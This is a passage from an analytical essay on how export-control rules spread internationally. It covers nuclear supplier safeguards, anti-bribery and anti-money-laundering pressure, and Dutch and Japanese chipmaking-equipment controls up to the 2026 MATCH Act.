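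| Period | American share |
|---|---|
| 1970–73 | 86% |
| 1974–77 | 45% |
| 1978–80 | 39% |

Most of the fall came before the act. European firms, some of them using American licences, had become serious competitors. The US government had also damaged its reputation in 1974 by refusing new enrichment orders, which worried countries whose reactors ran on American fuel.

Foreign buyers ordered twelve reactors between the act and GAO's report, and American companies won four of the orders, all from South Korea. Five of the other eight were heavy-water reactors, which American firms did not make. Romania bought four of these from Canada, whose export conditions were somewhat stricter than the American ones. As a member of the NPT, Romania could meet those conditions, and they evidently did not deter it.

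The clearest lost sale was in Argentina, which refused full-scope safeguards. The American company Combustion Engineering was a leading contender to supply a reactor vessel and components, but the contract went to a German firm. American industry officials estimated the loss at $60 million and 200 jobs for three years. South Korea insisted on a clause letting it cancel its American contracts if export licences came late, and in 1980 it bought two reactors from France. GAO was told that American policy had contributed somewhat to that choice, but it could not estimate the act's total effect.

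The gains were just as hard to measure. By 1981 Spain was moving towards full inspection and twelve more countries had ratified the NPT, but GAO could not tell whether American policy had influenced them. Argentina, Brazil, India and Pakistan had not changed their positions.

The value of a state's alternative to complying, A in the earlier terms, had risen too far. Until 1975 the United States had a monopoly on enriching uranium for the most common type of reactor. GAO expected that by the mid-1980s foreign plants could meet the needs of every foreign customer then under contract to the US government. American unreliability had given Europeans a reason to build those plants. The full-scope condition therefore became law just as the United States was losing the market position that might have let it enforce the condition.

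### Why the other suppliers came round

Strulak's dates and those in British government papers for 1991 show that other suppliers adopted the condition long after 1978. If American pressure had been decisive, they should have adopted it soon after that year, when American leverage was greater.

| Year | Suppliers adopting the condition on their own |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Canada |
| 1977 | Australia, Sweden |
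| 1978 | United States, Poland, Czechoslovakia |
| 1989 | Japan |
| 1990 | West Germany |
| 1991 | Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands |

West Germany adopted the condition largely for domestic reasons. The revelation in 1988 that a German company had supplied a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya led to an overhaul of German export controls. A West German official also told British diplomats that the condition would have minimal impact because his government already applied strict safeguards, according to Nonpro Archive's *Page 37 from FCO 177-779* (2023), a summary of a British file. West Germany also had less business to lose, since orders for new reactors had dwindled after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

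By March 1991 France had signalled that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023) summarises a conversation that May in which the French side was worried about existing commitments to India and Pakistan. The French also disliked being isolated in the European Community, which was moving towards a common foreign policy. In June France announced that it would join the NPT, which removed its old objection to tying exports to the treaty. Stewart adds that the end of the Cold War had made de Gaulle's policy of standing apart less useful, and that staying outside the treaty would have hurt French credibility on disarmament.

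Stewart nevertheless names the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme as the immediate reason for the group's revival, and Strulak also gives the Gulf War a large role. These events explain the adoption of full-scope safeguards less well. Japan and West Germany had already adopted the condition, and the suppliers met in The Hague on 5–7 March 1991, days after the fighting stopped and two months before IAEA inspectors began uncovering the programme. The condition would also have allowed suppliers to keep selling to Iraq, which belonged to the NPT and had accepted inspection of everything it declared.

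Iraq's purchases were much better evidence for controls on dual-use goods. Iraq had bought ordinary industrial equipment for facilities it kept secret, as Pakistan had before it. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, devices that some enrichment machines need to regulate the electricity supply to their motors. The suppliers were not holding meetings then, so Britain put its own controls on inverters and asked other manufacturing countries, one by one, to stop selling them. Some countries agreed to control such goods in the following years, but coverage grew slowly and had gaps. After the Gulf War the suppliers took only about a year to agree on a common list of some 65 dual-use items. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group, said that they had known of the problem before the war but that the war gave the initiative the support it needed for early agreement.

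On 3 April 1992, in Warsaw, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 27 members adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of new supply. The *Statement on full scope safeguards* (1992), published by the IAEA, was a policy declaration that each government had to apply through its own law. Members could honour existing contracts and make exceptions for safety. British officials noted that most members already had some form of the condition, but that the terms varied and enforcement had been uneven.

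American leverage probably explains some cancelled sales and the caution about enrichment and reprocessing. It explains much less of the move to full-scope safeguards, which governments made after it had become less costly for them and their own politics had changed. The 1978 act did keep the proposal to require these safeguards under discussion in the meantime. The United States tried and failed to get NPT members to endorse it in 1980, but a committee of their 1990 conference called for it, and the full membership endorsed it in 1995. Agreement among suppliers removed the old commercial objection, because a French firm that refused a sale no longer had to expect a German firm to take it.

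The shared rule soon affected India. France announced in 1993 that it would stop supplying Tarapur when its arrangement ended that October, and Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) described the Indian establishment as thrown "into a tizzy". But by 1994 other members were complaining that Russia was offering India enriched uranium and a power plant.

### The exemption for India

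India never accepted the condition, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons. In 2005 the United States, which had created the group in response to India's first test, set out to exempt India from the group's main rule. On 18 July President George W. Bush promised to work for full civil nuclear cooperation with India and to seek changes in American law and in the suppliers' rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. His administration wanted India as a strategic partner, with China's rise in mind, and reactor makers in several countries wanted to sell there.

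India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities and to open the civilian ones to inspectors. It also repeated its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and promised not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards, so India's military reactors stayed closed to inspectors. New Zealand was among the members that had pressed for stronger conditions, and its minister, Phil Goff, said in a statement carried by Scoop that "in the end we accepted the consensus reached". The Indian government, in a statement from the Embassy of India (2008), welcomed a "clean waiver".

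Supporters of the exemption could argue that India had not accepted the condition in thirty years and that inspecting some of its reactors was better than inspecting none. But the exemption rewarded a country that had stayed outside the treaty and built the bomb, while treaty members had given up that option to get the same trade. It also weakened the case against other exceptions. China, which joined the group in 2004, has kept building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that it had promised them before joining. In 2011 the group tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology, and The Hindu reported assurances from the United States, France and Russia that the change would not reduce India's exemption.

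Consensus protects the group's rule from a single member that wants to weaken it, but it gave much less protection when the United States was that member and several other large suppliers stood to gain.

### The United Arab Emirates gives up enrichment

The NPT allows enrichment and reprocessing as long as inspectors have access. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates made a legally binding promise to do neither on its own territory. The agreement gave it access to American nuclear technology, which also mattered for the four reactors it ordered from South Korea that December, because the Korean design included American technology.

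American leverage alone does not explain the promise, because the Emirates had published a policy renouncing domestic enrichment and reprocessing in April 2008, before signing the agreement. It had no enrichment industry to give up, and it wanted to reassure governments alarmed by Iran's nearby programme. The agreement turned this policy into an obligation. The Emirates also secured a provision allowing it to seek new terms if the United States offered another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

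Few buyers have wanted to follow. Taiwan accepted a similar ban in its renewed agreement, but Vietnam's 2014 agreement has no binding one. A buyer that can turn to Russia or France has little reason to promise more than those sellers ask. American negotiators also have competing aims. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* notes that such agreements are meant both to prevent proliferation and to help an American nuclear industry that increasingly depends on foreign customers and suppliers.

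### A Security Council order to every state

Abdul Qadeer Khan took enrichment designs from a Dutch plant to Pakistan in the 1970s and later ran a private network that sold the technology to other countries. In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which ordered every UN member to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for them, from terrorists, smugglers and other non-state actors. Members had to adopt and enforce laws to do this, including border and export controls. This was a different way of spreading export controls, because governments came under the obligation without joining a supplier group or buying anything.

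As UNICRI's *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024) points out, the resolution does not specify which materials, equipment or technologies states must control, so each government has to draw up its own list. States report to a Security Council committee, which records their laws in standard tables to find gaps. The committee cannot punish a state that does little.

States have carried out fewer than half of the obligations that the 1540 Committee tracks, according to *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?*, a George Mason University dissertation. It takes two explanations from the study of treaties. On the "managerial" view, governments fall short because they lack money, expertise or time, or do not understand what the rule requires. On the "enforcement" view, they weigh costs against benefits and do little unless someone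 makes them do more.

There is some evidence for each. Many poorer states have asked for help with drafting laws and training customs officers, and the United States and others have provided it. Gahlaut, who has trained officials in export controls, finds in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 Implementation* (2024) that the assistance process frustrates both donors and recipients and that its results may not last. Two decades of assistance should have achieved more if a shortage of skills were the whole problem. Governments also tend to do more when their neighbours do, which suggests that imitation or regional competition plays a part.

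Malaysia's case suggests that incentives can help such rules spread. A factory there had made enrichment parts for Khan's network, so the government almost certainly knew the risk. Yet the lower house of parliament passed a comprehensive export-control law only in April 2010, six years after the resolution and a week before the prime minister met President Obama in Washington. Malaysia could have written such a law much earlier, and the prospect of better relations with the United States is a likely reason for the timing.

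*Going it Alone*, an article in *Contemporary Security Policy*, describes how the United States has promoted export controls through the UN while increasingly enforcing its own rules abroad.

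## What studies of bribery and money-laundering law show about outside pressure

The Cold War and nuclear cases each involved only a few governments, so it is hard to separate the effect of American pressure from other changes at the time. Many more countries have adopted laws against foreign bribery and terrorist financing, so researchers can compare governments that came under pressure with those that did not.

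### American prosecutions of foreign firms

The United States was the first country to ban the bribery of foreign officials, in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977. American firms complained that their foreign rivals could still pay bribes. In 1997 the 29 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and five other states signed a convention that obliged each to pass a similar law. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster points out that the convention clearly requires states to pass the law but is vague about the resources they must put into enforcing it. Governments have a reason to hold back on enforcement, since prosecuting a national exporter may shift its contracts to a foreign rival. By the end of 2008, only ten of the 33 signatories other than the United States had completed a case.

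American prosecutors can also charge foreign companies. The act covers any company that issues shares on an American exchange. Opinio Juris' *How to Jump Start Enforcement of Anti-Bribery Laws* (2012) notes that officials have treated a payment through an American bank or an email from an American account as a sufficient link to American territory. Prosecutors rarely used this power at first. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, in *Policeman for the World*, count 53 successful prosecutions up to 2004, virtually none against foreign firms. They count more than 300 in the next 15 years, over a third against foreign firms.

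Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, tested whether American bribery prosecutions of foreign firms led the firms' home countries to enforce their own bribery laws. They followed the original OECD signatories to the Anti-Bribery Convention from 1998 to 2008 and modelled how long each took to bring its first case. An American prosecution of one of a country's firms multiplied the odds of a first case at home by about twenty, which would raise a 2 per cent chance in a given year to about 29 per cent. Germany and Britain both began enforcing their laws only after American authorities opened cases against Daimler and British Aerospace. Kaczmarek and Newman suggested that a foreign prosecution alerts other firms to the risk, wins money and support for local prosecutors, and gives opposition parties an issue.

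Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, repeated the test with ten more years of data and official OECD records instead of unofficial reports, and found a smaller effect. They counted later cases as well as first ones, because a government that has really changed its policy should keep prosecuting. Germany concluded cases every year from 2005 to 2018, while all of Hungary's came from a single investigation. The table gives the number by which an American prosecution multiplied the odds of enforcement at home.

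| Analysis | First case at home | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczmarek and Newman, 1998–2008 | 21 | not examined |
| Acorn and Allen, similar method, 1999–2018 | 4.5 | not examined |
| The same, counting repeated cases | 2.9 | 1.8 (could be chance) |
| The same, allowing for exposure to corruption | 1.6 (could be chance) | 1.2 (could be chance) |

Exposure to corruption, in the last row, is the value of a country's exports to countries with high corruption. A state whose firms sell a lot in such places will have more bribery for American and domestic prosecutors to find. Germany and Britain are large exporters, so they would probably have attracted American prosecutors and brought their own cases anyway. In Acorn and Allen's figures, exports to corrupt countries that were 2.7 times as large were associated with 1.7 times the odds of enforcement.

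The estimate in the last row is too imprecise to show that American prosecutions have no effect. Its margin of error runs from a fall of almost half in the odds of a first case to a more than fourfold rise. But the twentyfold figure that commentators repeated for years is almost certainly far too high, and there is no good evidence that the effect lasted beyond a country's first case.

Brewster (2020) gives the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention a larger role. Before it, charging American firms under the FCPA put them at a disadvantage. Once other rich countries had agreed to ban foreign bribery, American prosecutors could go after domestic and foreign firms alike, and foreign governments found it harder to object. When Brewster wrote, foreign companies had received seven of the ten largest FCPA penalties. But the convention took effect in 1999, and prosecutions surged only in the mid-2000s. To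 explain the surge, Christensen and his colleagues point to regulatory changes and to closer cooperation between governments after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The convention probably made the prosecutions acceptable abroad but was not enough to start them.

American support for the rule has since become less certain. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in new FCPA cases. When the Justice Department resumed them that June, it told prosecutors to weigh whether bribery had cost American companies business.

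### Lists of countries with weak money-laundering laws

The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, which disguises the profits of crime as legitimate income. After the September 2001 attacks, the task force also began to address terrorist financing. It has 39 members and cannot bind anyone, but over 200 economies have promised, through regional bodies, to follow its standards. Since February 2010 it has published a list, now known as the grey list, of countries whose laws fall short of those standards. Assessors grade each country against the standards. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for the list, and the task force adds it if it does not improve in time. The task force also keeps a blacklist, which includes North Korea and Iran, and asks governments to take stronger measures against the countries on it.

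The Financial Action Task Force's grey list imposes no penalty itself, but Morse (2019) argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks penalize the countries on it. Regulators fine banks that fail to examine risky customers closely, but there is no agreement on which countries are risky, so compliance departments rely on the list. They delay payments to and from a listed country, charge more for them, or close accounts. Local banks then press their own government for stricter rules, which banks seldom do. The government can't easily negotiate an end to the pressure, because the task force never ordered the banks to do anything. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Morse's book on the subject, writes that the lists spare Washington some of the political damage of direct coercion. They have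 included at least eighteen official American allies.

Morse compared how long listed and unlisted countries took to pass a strong law against terrorist financing. In 2009, about 20 per cent of the countries that were never listed had such a law, while none of those listed later had one. Five years after listing, almost all the listed countries had one, compared with about 25 per cent of the others. In a talk at UCLA's Burkle Center, Morse said listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. The countries that depended most on cross-border banking acted fastest, as the argument predicts. Germany and Brazil, which stayed off the list, were slower than some countries on it.

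The task force lists the countries with the weakest laws, which have the most room to improve, and tells each one what to fix. Some of them might have passed a law soon anyway, but that can't easily explain a gap between 25 per cent and nearly all, particularly as these countries had done so little in the eight years after 2001. This seems to me the strongest statistical finding on outside pressure and law.

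It is less clear that banks cause the damage. Morse found that foreign banks lent less to listed countries, but missing data limited that calculation to ten of the 47 listed countries. With all 47 included, the fall is small and could be due to chance. One reason may be that large banks buy detailed information about individual clients and have little use for a country-wide grade. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, reached the opposite result with newer methods and data closer to the date of each listing. They estimate that money inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and that only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss comes back after the country leaves the list. They also cite research on payment messages between banks, which found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments.

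The loss that officials expect may matter more to the spread of law than the actual loss. A finance minister who believes that the list will cut off the country's banks has the same reason to act whether or not the belief is accurate. The pressure therefore takes little effort to apply, though it could weaken if governments came to think the lists harmless.

### Laws passed and laws enforced

Nearly every state now has laws against money laundering. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96 per cent fully or largely meet the task force's standard on making it a crime. Practice is much worse, however. AML Intelligence's *Majority of countries deficient in countering terrorist financing, FATF reports warns* (2025) reports that 69 per cent of the countries assessed had major or structural weaknesses in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing.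 Leaked records from HSBC in Switzerland showed that bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. When researchers posed as suspicious customers, banks often failed to screen them properly, and those in wealthy countries were among the worst.

These figures measure different offences, and a low number of prosecutions does not always mean neglect. Fiji may have few terrorist financiers to catch, just as a country that exports little to corrupt states will have few bribery cases. Still, an outside assessor can read a statute quickly, while judging whether police and banks apply it takes long visits and much guesswork, so pressure tends to produce changes that assessors can easily check. The task force has tried to correct this by grading results as well as laws, and its latest round of assessments, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on results.

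It is even harder to establish whether the laws reduce crime. Morse finds that terrorist attacks become fewer and less deadly after countries adopt comprehensive laws, but cautions that governments worried about terrorism may also be taking other measures. There are no good figures for money laundering.

### How often sanctions succeed

Economic sanctions are a more common tool than prosecutions and lists, and the best-known data on them come from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), they scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got the result it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. By that measure, 70 of 204 cases (34 per cent) succeeded. The rate was 51 per cent when the sender wanted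 a modest policy change and 21 per cent when it wanted to stop a military adventure.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the study by Hufbauer and his co-authors, and accepted five. He argued that military force had decided 18 of them, that in eight the target had never made the concession, that six were trade disputes, and that three were impossible to judge. His count lowers the success rate from 35 per cent to 4. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Pape required sanctions to work as a substitute for force, whereas Hufbauer and his co-authors gave credit when sanctions contributed alongside it.

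Both counts consist mainly of imposed sanctions, so they leave out many of the cases where a threat was enough. Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) found that a significant number of disputes ended before any sanctions began, and that these produced larger concessions. This follows from the condition for compliance given earlier. A state that believes the threat and has little to lose by complying gives in at once, so sanctions fall mostly on states that care a great deal about the issue or think the sender is bluffing. Suppose a government makes 100 demands, 30 targets yield to the threat, and 14 of the other 70 yield after sanctions. The success rate is 20 per cent if only imposed sanctions are counted, but 44 per cent if threats are included.

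In the Toshiba case, for example, a researcher who started measuring in August 1988, when Congress passed its sanctions, would miss what Japan had conceded in 1987.

Counting threats introduces its own bias, because governments choose demands they expect to win and have reason not to disclose private threats that failed. The success rates for threats could therefore be too high by an unknown amount.

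### What carries over to chips

Foundries such as TSMC already do some of the enforcement for chip controls, as banks do for the Financial Action Task Force, and a bank or insurer might avoid a data centre with a doubtful owner. But banks lose little by abandoning a small, poor country, where business is risky and brings in little money, whereas a buyer of several thousand AI chips is one of the best customers a seller could have. Sellers therefore have a strong motive to accept a weak explanation of where the chips will end up, and they have no neutral grading of countries' export controls to help them judge when to be suspicious.

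Lobbying could work similarly in some places. Data-centre operators who need American chips have a reason to ask their governments for stricter controls, as bankers did in the Philippines. Manufacturers who sell equipment to China have a reason to oppose them.

The larger difference is in the rules themselves. The United States had its own bribery law for twenty years before the OECD convention, and task force assessors grade American law too. Hardly any government publicly defends bribery or terrorist financing, and no great power punishes a country for banning them. Chip controls target China, which trades heavily with many of the countries concerned and can retaliate, so complying does them far more harm. American companies must also obey the chip controls, but Washington alone decides when to relax them. A safety rule that bound American AI developers as well as foreign ones would be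 closer to the bribery convention.

The gap between law and enforcement is likely to be at least as wide for chips. American officials can read another country's control list, but smuggled servers are difficult to trace. A government that wanted to satisfy Washington with little effort could pass a strict law and assign few people to enforce it, which is roughly what Japan did with CoCom's list before 1987.

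## Chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan

Chinese companies can design competitive AI chips, but they need foreign machines to make them in quantity. Most of the important machines come from three countries. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make much of the equipment that etches, coats and inspects silicon wafers, and Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with them. ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography, where its only large rivals are Nikon and Canon of Japan. If Washington stopped only its own firms, Chinese factories could buy many of the same machines elsewhere. It therefore needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales too, and both have since written controls on these machines into their own law.

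### The machine that never reached China

In 2018 the Chinese foundry SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine from ASML for about $150 million, and the Dutch government granted an export licence. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the decision was the Dutch government's alone.

The US Commerce Department first looked for a way to block the sale on its own authority. Reuters reported in January 2020 that officials had checked whether the machine contained enough American parts to fall under the de minimis rule. It did not, so Washington had to persuade the Dutch. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and during Rutte's visit to the White House in July 2019 an American official gave the Dutch an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had expired by then, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML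 has still never shipped one of these machines to China (Stanciuc, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act*, 2026).

American persuasion almost certainly changed the outcome, because the same government had approved the sale a year earlier. Agreeing was also easy for the Dutch, because they needed no new law and ASML could sell every such machine it built to TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

### Washington acts first

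On 7 October 2022 BIS published much broader controls without waiting for its allies. They required a licence for almost anything American that a Chinese factory would use to make advanced chips, which the rule defined as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, and storage memory with 128 or more layers. Any "US person", meaning an American company, citizen or resident, also needed a licence to support production at such a factory, even if no American goods were involved. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, while its Dutch and Chinese engineers carried on.

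American officials knew this could not last. One told Reuters at the time that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", a remark that CSIS quotes in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. The Dutch were reluctant, and in November 2022 their trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one.

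U.S., Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023. None of the three governments published a text, so outsiders can infer its terms only from the rules that followed.

### What the Dutch and Japanese rules cover

Japan announced its rules in March 2023 and put them into force on 23 July. They require licences for 23 types of equipment, including machines for lithography and for cleaning, coating and etching wafers. The Dutch regulation took effect on 1 September.

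The Dutch rule sets two tests for lithography machines. The first is a resolution of 45 nanometres or less, calculated as 0.25 times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can collect). Immersion machines shine 193-nanometre light through a film of water and reach an aperture of 1.35, which gives a resolution of about 36 nanometres (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35). The best machines that work without water have an aperture of 0.93 and a resolution of about 52 nanometres, so the rule doesn't cover them.

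The second test is overlay, which is how accurately a machine places one layer of a chip on top of another. The rule covers machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. A factory without extreme ultraviolet machines has to print its finest layers in several passes, and small errors between passes ruin the chip. SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips this way. Under the overlay test, ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines needed a licence, but its older NXT:1970i and 1980i did not.

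Both governments relied on existing laws. CSIS traces the Dutch regulation to Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state, for reasons of public security or human rights, control goods that are not on the common European list. The Union cannot impose such a control itself. Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

These laws work mainly by listing goods, and allied governments have few other legal ways to control exports. No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The EU and its members have no standing list of forbidden buyers and have to use sanctions law against particular companies, while Japan's list covers only organisations involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Controls on unlisted goods also generally require a military or weapons use. A Dutch official who wants to keep an ordinary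 spare part out of an advanced Chinese factory therefore has few legal grounds for blocking the export, whereas BIS can block it because of what the factory makes.

But CSIS concludes that missing powers only partly explain the gap, since allies can generally add machines to their lists when they want to. Willingness and the capacity to enforce also matter.

Neither rule mentions China. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the measure was not aimed at any one country. In a letter to parliament in March 2023, Schreinemacher gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as foreign weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership, which is an industrial aim.

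Chinese customers used the delay to buy machines. ASML could ship under its existing licences until the end of 2023, although the Dutch government withdrew part of one licence shortly before then. Chinese customers accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024, when they mostly bought models that the Dutch rule did not yet cover.

### The exemption of December 2024

In October 2023 BIS applied the zero de minimis threshold to the two older ASML models when the buyer was making advanced chips. Because the Netherlands did not yet control these models itself, ASML needed US permission to send the Dutch machines to some Chinese customers.

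On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government announced that it would require its own licence for exports of ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i machines. From the next day, ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government. The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, said that technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting the equipment. ASML called the change technical and did not alter its financial forecast. The change immediately returned decisions about these exports to the Netherlands, which may have been its main appeal to the Dutch government.

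In July 2024, Bloomberg had reported that American officials were also making a larger threat, telling allies they might use the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology.

BIS expanded the rule on 2 December 2024, when it also added 140 companies to the Entity List. According to CSIS, the rule now covered foreign chipmaking equipment containing any amount of American integrated circuits, and it counted a chip as American if American machines had helped to make it. In effect, that included every chip in the world, and since all modern chipmaking machines contain chips, the test for American inputs excluded almost none of them.

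BIS then exempted more than thirty countries.

| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Exempt | The Netherlands, Japan, most of the European Union, Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand |
| Not exempt | South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Israel and the rest of the world |

Suppose a Japanese company and a South Korean company make the same etching machine, and a Chinese factory wants one. The Japanese company applies to its own trade ministry, which decides under Japanese law. The South Korean company needs a licence from BIS, which will probably refuse, and the South Korean government has no say in that decision. The exemption depends on where the goods are shipped from, so even a Dutch company would need an American licence to ship a covered machine to China from a factory in Singapore.

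The exemption makes legislation attractive. Once American law covers the machine, the exporter needs BIS's approval to sell it even if its own government refuses to legislate. By legislating, the government regains authority over these sales and recovers some of them, because its officials can approve applications that BIS would have rejected.

Good laws don't fully explain the list, since many of the exempt countries make no chipmaking machines and had nothing to control. BIS lost nothing by including them, and probably did so because it trusted them and wanted to avoid a quarrel with Europe. The exemption was an incentive mainly for the few countries with an equipment industry. It confirmed a bargain the Netherlands and Japan had already made, and it showed South Korea and Taiwan what their own control lists would have to contain.

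The Dutch added some measuring and inspection machines to their list in April 2025.

### What the allies did not match

American controls differ most from Dutch and Japanese ones on servicing. Advanced chipmaking machines need constant attention, and ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. American companies are barred from doing this at advanced Chinese factories. Dutch and Japanese companies are still allowed to service machines there, including models their governments would no longer let them sell, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

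ASML's president for China, Shen Bo, said in late 2023 that the company had close to 1,400 lithography and measuring machines installed in China. In 2025 the US House of Representatives' committee on China found that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, before the controls took hold.

ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines in China's most advanced factories to stop working within a year if foreign servicing ends. ChinaTalk has doubts, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and those engineers could go to work for the factories. Parts would be harder to replace. A lithography machine regularly needs a new excimer laser, the source of its light, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. China's RSLaser might take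 over some of this work. Chinese etching and coating machines are already close to the standard needed for advanced chips, but Chinese lithography machines are not, so a servicing ban would do the most damage through ASML.

The allies also kept selling many immersion machines. The Dutch government can license the sale of a machine to a factory that makes ordinary chips, and the least accurate immersion machines need no licence. American critics object that a factory can buy machines to make ordinary chips and later use them to make more advanced ones.

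The Dutch government defends the difference mainly on the principle that each country should set its own export rules. It also says that its controls are already among Europe's strictest. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. Japan has said less in public, but it would struggle to reconcile a ban on servicing machines only in China with a rule that it says is not aimed at any country.

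Dassen's argument is somewhat persuasive for etching and coating machines, where Chinese firms are close behind. It is less so for lithography, because China already has strong reasons to replace ASML and has been trying to for years. Selling China more machines would give its factories more capacity in the meantime.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress proposed a law to end the difference. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, would first require officials to list the equipment that China cannot mass-produce to the market leader's standard. The list would have to include every immersion lithography machine, whatever its overlay. The government would then have until 150 days after enactment to negotiate with every "allied supplier country", meaning any friendly state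 that makes listed equipment.

An ally would have to stop sales of the listed equipment to all of China, except to existing factories owned by foreign companies. It would also have to block all servicing, and exports of any item that American law could cover, to every Chinese factory that makes advanced chips and every Chinese factory belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The bill defines servicing to include remote software updates, training and maintenance advice.

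If any ally had not complied after 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's machines, by using the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the supply of essential American components. The department could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking verifiable steps to legislate. It could lift the American controls after the ally had legislated, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own controls. The act would expire after five years.

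The last two provisions go further than the 2024 exemption. The United States could choose whether to lift its controls for an ally, but it would have to restore them as a penalty if the ally later changed its mind.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April. American Compass, a conservative think tank, says a stronger version is in the package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. Representative Michael Baumgartner, the lead sponsor in the House, offered a softer version in June as an amendment to the House's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

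| Term | House bill, spring 2026 | Amendment offered in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Policy on exports to listed factories | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at those factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |

The June text is stricter in one respect, because an ally would also count as having weakened its controls if it did so "through licensing administration policies or practices". This addresses the problem seen in Japan before 1987, when laws were strict but enforcement was lax. It would also give American officials grounds to examine how the Dutch and Japanese governments handle individual license applications.

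The sponsors' main argument is about fairness. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts says that the present arrangement "puts American companies last" because they obey stricter rules than their foreign competitors. The sponsors also want to close the gaps left by restricting only named buyers, since a listed company can order through a front company. A ban covering all of China would make this harder. In the same announcement, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second-largest and America's third-largest.

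The bill's supporters present the threat as a last resort. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, calls it prudent to seek partnership before imposing extraterritorial controls. FDD Action (2026), another supporter, says the bill is meant to close the "allied gap".

The commercial and security arguments partly conflict. If fairness were the only concern, Washington could let American companies service Chinese factories again. The sponsors reject that because they want the factories to stop making advanced chips. Fairness does explain why American toolmakers have a strong interest in the bill, and why lawmakers who might not follow lithography closely would support it. ChinaTalk says servicing in China brings in up to a quarter of an allied company's income, but ASML's share must be smaller this year, since all its Chinese business makes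 up about a fifth of sales.

### The Dutch campaign against the bill

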